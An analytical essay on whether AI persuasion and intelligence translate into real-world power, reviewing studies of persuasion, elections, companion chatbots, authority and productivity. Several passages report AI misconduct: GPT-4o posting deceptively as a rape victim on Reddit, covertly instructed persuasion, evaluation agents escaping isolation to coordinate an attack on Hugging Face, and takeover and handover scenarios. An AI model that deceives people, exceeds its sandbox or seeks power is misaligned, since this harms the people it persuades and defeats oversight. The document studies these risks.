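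The best evidence that personal data could matter comes from Moore and colleagues. When o3 could see what its human targets valued, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%. The second figure comes from only 18 games, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included games they had planned to exclude. The effect might still be real, because o3 knew how its targets felt about the things the proposals would change, whereas it is hard to tell which argument will work on somebody just from knowing that they are 45 and vote Labour. An AI that had managed someone's email for a year might have information this useful on many subjects, and the large political studies did not test anything like that.

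### How much do quantity and speed explain?

Today's AI seems to change opinions more than people do mainly because it can say more, and say it faster, but some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 19,145 participants and used the same facts-and-evidence prompt as the 2025 study. In their first experiment, the prompt made almost no difference overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Across both experiments, the prompt made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but the GPT models considerably less so.

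This is evidence against a simple rule that telling an AI to use more facts makes it more persuasive. It is weaker evidence against a link between persuasion and the facts a listener actually receives, since newer models may supply plenty without being told. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of people who supported a policy, which can respond differently from an average rating. They confirm that AI can persuade more than ordinary campaign material. On one immigration question, the AI raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges.

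Part of the AI's advantage may come from how people behave when they think they are talking to an AI. Geoff Tomaino and a colleague had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts*. They saw little point in trying to convince an AI because they thought its opinions were fixed.

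This makes the experiment with the slowed-down AI harder to interpret. Nobody told the listeners what they were talking to, but a reply of almost 300 words within a second strongly suggests an AI. Listeners rated the slowed AI as more human-like, so they may also have argued with it more. Part of the 4.2-point drop could therefore come from a change in how listeners behaved rather than from the missing facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

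Two findings suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Slowing the AI lowered listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Those ratings fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations reduce belief whether or not people recognise the AI as an AI. A better test would keep the AI fast and wordy but limit it to a dozen claims.

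Speed alone is also not enough. Every model in the 2025 study could write far faster than a person, yet the smallest ones were much less persuasive than the best. The slowed AI tied with debaters who had spent years in competition and some 16 hours researching the issues, so it was about as persuasive as they were, word for word. Finding 37 claims that bear on a particular listener's doubts takes knowledge and skill, even if it takes little insight into that listener. In the earlier formula, ability and speed look like complements. Current models are capable enough that slowing them down makes them much less persuasive, but researchers don't yet know how much more persuasive a more intelligent model would be at human speed.

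Writing even faster would probably help the AI little, because the listener has to read everything. The AI wrote six or seven replies of 294 words each, or about 1,900 words per conversation. An ordinary reader needs about eight minutes to read that much, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, including the time the listener spent typing. Adding claims also has diminishing returns. Tripling them from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points, so gaining another four might take more than 100 claims, which few people would read. At that limit, an AI would have to choose its claims better, and understanding the listener might matter more than it does now.

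To keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting and did not let the persuaders type while waiting for a reply. Campaigners don't normally face these restrictions. A campaigner at a desk could paste in prepared answers, or have an AI draft them, and would then be nearly as fast as the AI.

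## Does persuasive skill give AI influence outside experiments?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". AI models have since changed more minds in typed conversations than champion debaters have. It is less clear that persuasion came well before other abilities, because those results date from 2026, the same year Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Little evidence of strange outcomes has emerged outside experiments.

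### Three accounts of the gap

Tadepalli (2026) quotes Altman's forecast in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and looks for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

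The election results are weak evidence, since Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. Ads made with AI also lack the back-and-forth that worked so well in experiments. The reply rate is more informative because it measures whether people respond at all, a step that experiments skip.

Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these are only the operations OpenAI caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice. Tadepalli argues that AI is more persuasive in experiments because experiments make persuasion easy. People who sign up have already agreed to read long messages, whereas a canvasser has to get someone's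 attention before they close the door. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they trust the AI by default.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and deceiving people. By this standard, Linch places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. He thinks the experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world. His disagreement with the experiments is therefore partly about what counts as persuasion, since a model that persuades better than canvassers in writing could still be a poor diplomat.

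Linch also describes a contrary case, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Its accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments the same model had written for similar discussions, it reached only about the 78th percentile. Its posts on the live forum also falsely claimed to come from a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The result is evidence against the idea that AI persuades only paid volunteers, because it came from unpaid people in a real setting. But people visit that forum to hear counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

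Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, and about $100 with traditional methods. Since a model writes arguments for almost nothing, most of the remaining cost is presumably that of reaching people.

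### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants kept the ordinary version, while others got one with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

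The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden persuasion would shift a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw an argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page partway through. Most political subjects would have been harder to bring up. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

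The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only a factor of about two in this roughly tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received at least one argument because of the hidden instructions, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they did not change their minds more.

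A chatbot that has to stay unnoticed can't use the long, fact-filled replies that persuade people in experiments. One that exceeds this limit gets noticed, as Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

An AI that is open about its purpose has to find people who are willing to talk. Only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. That rate is in the same range as the 1.7% who answered the campaign's chatbot. It is only a rough guide, because the figure is second-hand and the result depends heavily on who invites people and how.

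Some people choose to bring up politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

### Rival messages, fading and distrust

People who listen to an AI usually hear from others as well. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, but a later correction reversed the effect of the conversations that promoted the theory. In an election, each party can use similar models to answer the other, but it can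 only answer claims it knows about, and private conversations are harder to monitor than television ads. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions to detect new political slants.

Effects also fade, as they did in the controlled studies. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that shift remained three weeks later. Weekly surveys showed no sign of effects building up over the eight weeks of hidden arguments, though repetition could in principle make up for the fading.

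The fading of persuasive effects matters less when an AI only has to persuade someone to act once. A bank transfer or a disclosed password has its effect even if the person regrets it the next morning.

Distrust could weaken persuasion over a longer period. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people in experiments give models the benefit of the doubt, and that models would lose their power to persuade if they proved unreliable. In the eight-week study, where the persuasive effect was small, users of the biased assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted their assistant about as much as the other group trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages.

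Knowing that they are talking to an AI can even make people easier to persuade. Tomaino found that they argue back less because they assume its opinions are fixed. The AI's advantage shrank when he told participants that it could change its mind or gave them the goal of persuading it, and disappeared when they couldn't reply to its messages. Many people enter political arguments hoping to win, so the advantage may be smaller there than in a chat about morning exercise.

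### Slow adoption

Political campaigns have only begun to use conversational AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number experimenting with chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. One candidate, Ace Parsi of West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", said that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting business expect a revolution, while others consider text messages a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. The UK AI Security Institute sees little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

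The lack of visible effects in 2026 is therefore partly due to a lack of attempts. Attempts seem likely to become more common, because the technology is cheap and campaigns gain experience with it in each election. But wider use won't necessarily solve the attention problem, since people might reply even less often than they do now if every campaign's chatbot texted every voter.

### A worked example

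The number of votes an AI changes is roughly the product of four factors: reach (the share of voters it can contact), uptake (the share of those contacted who take part), the effect on each participant, and persistence (the share of the effect that lasts until election day). The table applies this to a million voters, with the conversations held a month before the election.

| Situation | Reach | Uptake | Effect (points) | Persistence | Votes changed per million |
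|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody takes part, as in an experiment | 100% | 100% | 21 | 40% | 84,000 |
| A campaign chatbot texts voters about a little-known policy | 50% | 1.7% | 21 | 40% | about 710 |
| The same chatbot argues about a famous candidate | 50% | 1.7% | 2 | 40% | about 70 |
| A popular assistant has hidden instructions on a little-known policy | 30% | 51% | 2 | 40% | about 1,200 |

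The reach figures are invented. The 1.7% is the reply rate from the midterms, and the 21-point effect and the 51% uptake come from Velez and colleagues. The effect in the last row is their 1-point shift divided by the 51% who received an argument because of the instructions, so it is very uncertain and could be zero. The 2 points for a famous candidate and the 40% persistence are close to what controlled studies found. The example assumes that people who reply to a campaign are as persuadable as paid volunteers, which is probably generous.

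Because the factors are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the factor with the most room to grow limits the result most. In the second row, the effect could rise at most about fivefold, from 21 points to 100, while uptake could rise almost 60-fold. Even an AI that permanently convinced everyone who replied would change only 8,500 votes per million.

The assistant in the last row has a tenth of the campaign chatbot's effect per person but changes more votes, because people already use it. Even 1,200 votes per million is 0.12%, which could decide only a very close election.

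### When people come for advice

Commercial persuasion avoids most of these obstacles, since shoppers often ask a chatbot what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

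| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot promoted particular books. Labels did not significantly reduce its success. Fewer than one in four people reported any bias when it promoted books without a warning, and only about 15% did when it concealed its intent.

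Readers could then exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people chose, but apparently not how much they wanted it. The choice of a novel was also easy to influence, because the shoppers had asked for help, many probably had no firm preference, and they decided on the spot, before any effect could fade. People might take more care when choosing a mortgage or a surgeon.

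This kind of influence could still be large in total. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. If chatbots follow their instructions, the companies that write those instructions would gain most of this influence. An AI with aims of its own could steer people in the same way if its owner didn't notice.

Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, leaving out any instruction to persuade in half of the set-ups. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 unprompted replies they examined, compared with 63% of human replies on Reddit. The most common technique was ordinary logical argument, and the study did not measure whether anybody changed their mind. Such habits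 would give an AI influence in the sense used here only if they pushed people consistently in a chosen direction.

Even a small persuasive effect could matter in a widely used product. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products every week. Huxiu argues that if one AI service became the main way people searched, shopped and learned about politics, small effects would add up to great power for the platform. It adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media.

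### Companions and devotion

Most persuasion experiments last minutes, while some people talk to the same AI companion every day for months. These users already give the companion their attention, and they may tell it things that no campaign could find out. The eight-week study lasted long enough for familiarity to develop, but its assistant helped people plan trips and check facts rather than acting as a companion.

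Some users have become devoted to AI systems without anyone intending it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He argued this publicly, and Google fired him. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users who were attached to the older model protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o had planned this.

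Other cases involve delusion. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he described his plan. Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case is better evidence that an AI can reinforce an intention than that it can create one.

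OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those rates still held among 1.2 billion users, they would amount to 1.8 million and 840,000 people, respectively. Many of the 840,000 would presumably have been ill even without ChatGPT.

These cases matter because experiments report averages. To win an election, an AI has to shift a large population a little, and the evidence suggests that this is difficult. To get a package delivered or a server protected, it might need only a few people who would do almost anything for it. We can infer very little about how many such people there are from an average shift of 0.034 standard deviations. But an AI that relied on them would have to find ones with the right job or skills. It would also have to keep them from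 telling anyone, which may be hardest with people whose families are already worried about them.

### Charisma and Hitler's oratory

Charisma differs from argument because people follow a charismatic leader partly for who they think the leader is. Voice, confidence, physical presence and the enthusiasm of others in the room all contribute. The typed conversations in the main experiments tested almost none of this. Linch names Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions and Donald Trump on television as examples of the best human persuaders, and neither is known mainly for making a lot of checkable claims quickly. An AI can generate a convincing voice and face, but the text experiments provide little evidence about whether crowds would follow it.

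A stronger AI might also influence the people around its target. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which AI systems influence someone's allies, constituents and social media feed all at once. This could be far more effective than debating with the person, because people often fail to resist a belief that many of those they trust hold. But the AI systems would have to be present throughout the person's life and push in the same direction, and systems in that position would already have a great deal of influence.

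In a passage that Ricón quotes in Nintil, the blogger Scott Alexander says that Hitler took over a continent through his skill at oratory and his understanding of people's darkest prejudices, and asks why a superintelligence should do worse. Ricón agrees that few people could have done what Hitler did. Hitler used his speeches to recruit members for a tiny party and soon led it. But many Germans were already furious about their country's position after the First World War, and his programme grew out of the same sense of humiliation. Ricón argues that even superhuman persuasion would not have convinced Germans that paperclips were the only thing worth making.

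The election results support Ricón's view. Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932, with the same leader and much the same message. In between, the Depression put millions of Germans out of work. The comparison is imperfect, because Prussia, the largest German state, still banned Hitler from speaking in public at the time of the first election. Even so, a change in what voters wanted seems to explain the 14-fold increase better than a change in his oratory.

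Alexander himself partly credits Hitler's understanding of existing prejudices, so the two writers' views are closer than they first appear. A persuader can succeed by recognising what people want before rivals do, which is a kind of prediction and therefore a form of intelligence. An AI that had read millions of conversations might be very good at this, but it would still depend on many people already sharing a wish that it could use.

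Ricón also weakens his paperclip example by conceding that Hitler could have gained power with his original programme and then turned to paperclips. Similarly, an AI or the people behind it could win support by promising something popular and then pursue a different goal. The audience's wishes would limit how the persuader gained power, but would limit what it did next only if its supporters could take that power back. Germans soon lost the means to do so, because Hitler's government banned all other parties within six months of his becoming chancellor.

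## Does power come from authority and trust more than from ability?

Hitler's speeches won him votes, but he could ban other parties only after he became chancellor and the police and civil service took his orders. An AI system could likewise reason and argue well and still lack power because nobody had given it authority.

### Patel on leaders and firms

In his May 2026 essay on intelligence and power, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and work with them. Donald Trump has great power because the US government gives its president a lot of authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong idea about power, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else.

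Donald Trump's career is a rough test of whether power comes from authority or ability. He lost command of the US armed forces in January 2021 and regained it in January 2025. His intelligence can't have changed enough to explain either event, so the immediate source of this power was the presidency. But ability helped him win the office back, since he needed political skill as well as fame, money and voters who were unhappy with the government.

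Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He doubts only that AI is acquiring them. Companies make their models smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, he argues, and skill at those tasks has little to do with power. The persuasion experiments weaken this argument somewhat, because they show that general-purpose models have at least one political skill, persuasion.

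Patel also thinks intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel attributes this to spillovers, because people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel's historical example is more convincing. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it build an empire.

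Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. The law would give these firms much of their authority by letting them own property and sign contracts, and they would earn trust by delivering what customers ordered. If they started with 0.1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would take nine years to pass half of the market. Rivals and regulators could see this happening but might find it hard to object while each step was legal and customers were pleased.

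Grace points out that many arguments for AI catastrophe would apply equally to corporations, which pursue goals of their own and can do far more than any individual. People have so far kept corporations more or less under control. She says one possible reason is that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in a little. Employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, but a fully automated firm would have no employees to do this.

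### A city's water supply

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2025) applies a similar argument to economic growth. He argues that growth is constrained by shortages of land, water and energy, by the trial and error that every physical product requires, and by politics. He doesn't think intelligence is the binding constraint, since humanity already has more cognitive ability than at any time in its history. He expects AI to raise productivity greatly, but not to produce the growth of 10% to 20% a year that some people predict.

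Fukuyama's remark about humanity's cognitive ability doesn't settle the matter, since the world also has more machines than ever and more would still be useful. His example about drinking water is more convincing. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that we already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionized workers fear for their jobs, businesses don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" also buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He says a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way of overcoming it.

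That goes too far. Fukuyama himself says the missing element is a plan for putting the system in place in a particular city, and intelligence helps with planning. A good planner might find charges that poor households could afford, or work out which opponents would accept compensation.

Such reforms succeeded in Phnom Penh, where the water utility cut its losses to leaks and theft from around 70% of its water in the early 1990s to less than 10% by the late 2000s. The utility's director, Ek Sonn Chan, was evidently very able, but he also had foreign funding, the authority to discipline corrupt staff, and enough government support to make powerful customers pay their bills. The reforms seem to have needed both good planning and authority. An AI adviser could perhaps have proposed the same measures, but somebody with his authority would have had to carry them out.

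### Trust and legal rights

Grace describes a legal obstacle that AI systems face and most people don't. What a person gains from living in a modern society depends on whether they have a job, citizenship, an income or a high office. An AI without such rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics even if it knew everything that people know. The obstacle is greatest for an AI that obeys the law. Ricón's imaginary AI, for example, gets around it by registering a company under a stolen identity.

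The other obstacle is trust. Employers don't understand AI systems well enough to know what values they have or how they will behave in a particular case. A system whose aims differ slightly from its employer's does the job slightly less well. Even a system with exactly the right aims is a risk to its employer if nobody can verify them. Grace expects that people will often give the job to humans or simpler tools when trust matters and AI isn't hugely better.

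Verification could give an AI more authority without making it more intelligent. Suppose an AI manager would save a company $50,000 a year, but the company estimates a 1% chance each year that the AI will cause a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the company keeps its human manager. If inspectors could establish that the risk was only 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $10,000 and the company would switch to the AI.

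### How an AI could acquire authority

A reader replying to Patel argues that AI systems may not need authority over people, because copies of a model could form their own organization. Human organizations need people with different talents, and power goes to whoever can direct them. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could instead divide the work among themselves.

AI agents have already coordinated without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But coordinating gave them no authority over outsiders such as banks or suppliers, which would still have dealt only with a person or a registered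 company. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that human-level AI would make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible.

An AI can also earn authority by being useful. The economist Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of its staff. Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to this.

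An AI in that role would hold no office, but it would shape the analysis that reaches the president. The council could stop using it at any time, at least at first. Furman is concerned about the junior economists who learn by doing this work. If the council stopped training them, it might eventually have too few people who could check the AI's analysis or take over from it, which could make the AI's authority hard to withdraw.

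Finally, people may choose to give AI authority. Grace imagines AI systems that cannot vote or own property but speak very persuasively, and she sees a constant risk that people will give them power because they claim to be an oppressed minority. Others expect people to give up control because they see no alternative. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

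Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people in the industry share it because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. These reports describe a small circle, but some of those people build the AI systems themselves.

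### The dispute over decision-making in November 2026

The subject became a public dispute on November 25, 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare the choice to letting cars drive themselves. They think that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

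Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

- In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- In the same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to humans.
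- In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei replied the same day. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those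 remarks concern particular tasks and fit his distinction. The imagined economy doesn't fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he presented it as only one possibility and said people's values could guide the distribution.

Other AI leaders had defended human control before this exchange, and Mills quoted some of them in her first report. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written, after an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics, that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier in November, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a terrible idea. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his reply, accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans without making their products any different. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg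 Brockman endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They evidently think authority alone might not keep people in control if AI's abilities grew too far beyond theirs.

Amodei's distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply when there are many tasks. If an official has to approve 200 AI-prepared benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, they have 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little to check a complicated case. The official keeps the formal authority, but the AI in effect makes most of the decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could lose control in this way without anyone deciding to hand it over.

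### Longer tasks and small productivity gains

The rapid rise of one kind of AI ability allows a rough test of Fukuyama's claim. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI models' "time horizons" for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

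METR's time horizon trend seems solid, though the individual horizons are less so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

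The economy shows much less change. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees signs that AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are no guide to AI's influence, because they measure the effect of spending rather than of anything the AI does. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI.

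This comparison counts against the idea that greater ability quickly turns into economic influence by itself. The result is more striking because AI companies also added computing power, tools and users over the same period.

But the comparison can't establish that something other than intelligence is the limit. The two measures have no common unit, so nobody can say how much extra output a tenfold longer horizon should bring. At the current rate of doubling, a firm that takes a year to deploy a model is also using one with about a tenth of the latest horizon, and a firm that takes two years is using one with about a hundredth. The productivity figures for 2026 therefore largely reflect weaker models, which may not have been good enough. A business may also need a system that succeeds 99% of the time, while time horizons describe tasks at which models fail half the time.

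Most work is also unlike software tasks with clear answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If valuable work mostly depends on this kind of judgement, a lack of intelligence could still be limiting AI even as its time horizons grow.

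Comparing firms that can buy the same models is more informative, because it holds the AI's intelligence fixed. In July 2026, Furman described three groups of firms to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* [Has AI really raised productivity?] (2026). Perhaps 10% have learned to use AI and become much more productive. Most have not yet used it on a large scale. Others have become less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet seen results. The table combines Furman's 10% with invented figures.

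| Firms | Share of the economy | Change in productivity | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI well | 10% | +20% | +2 points |
| Still learning | 10% | −5% | −0.5 points |
| Hardly use it | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| All firms | 100% | +1.5% | +1.5 points |

A gain of 1.5% spread over three years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Yet if every firm caught up with the best group, productivity would rise by 20% without any better models. Furman believes that firms use only a fraction of what existing models can do, and that productivity would keep improving even if the models didn't. The comparison's main weakness is that the successful firms may have work that suits AI unusually well, such as programming. In that case, the others would need more capable models as well as better management.

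Furman forecasts that US labour productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year. After ten years, an hour of work would produce about 10% more than it otherwise would have. That is a large gain by historical standards, but some people in Silicon Valley expect growth of 10% every year.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine when society feels the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

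Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They would then ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. In this view, people can improve institutions just as they can improve any other input.

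Some of their evidence, though, points to a lack of ability that better institutions would not fix. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

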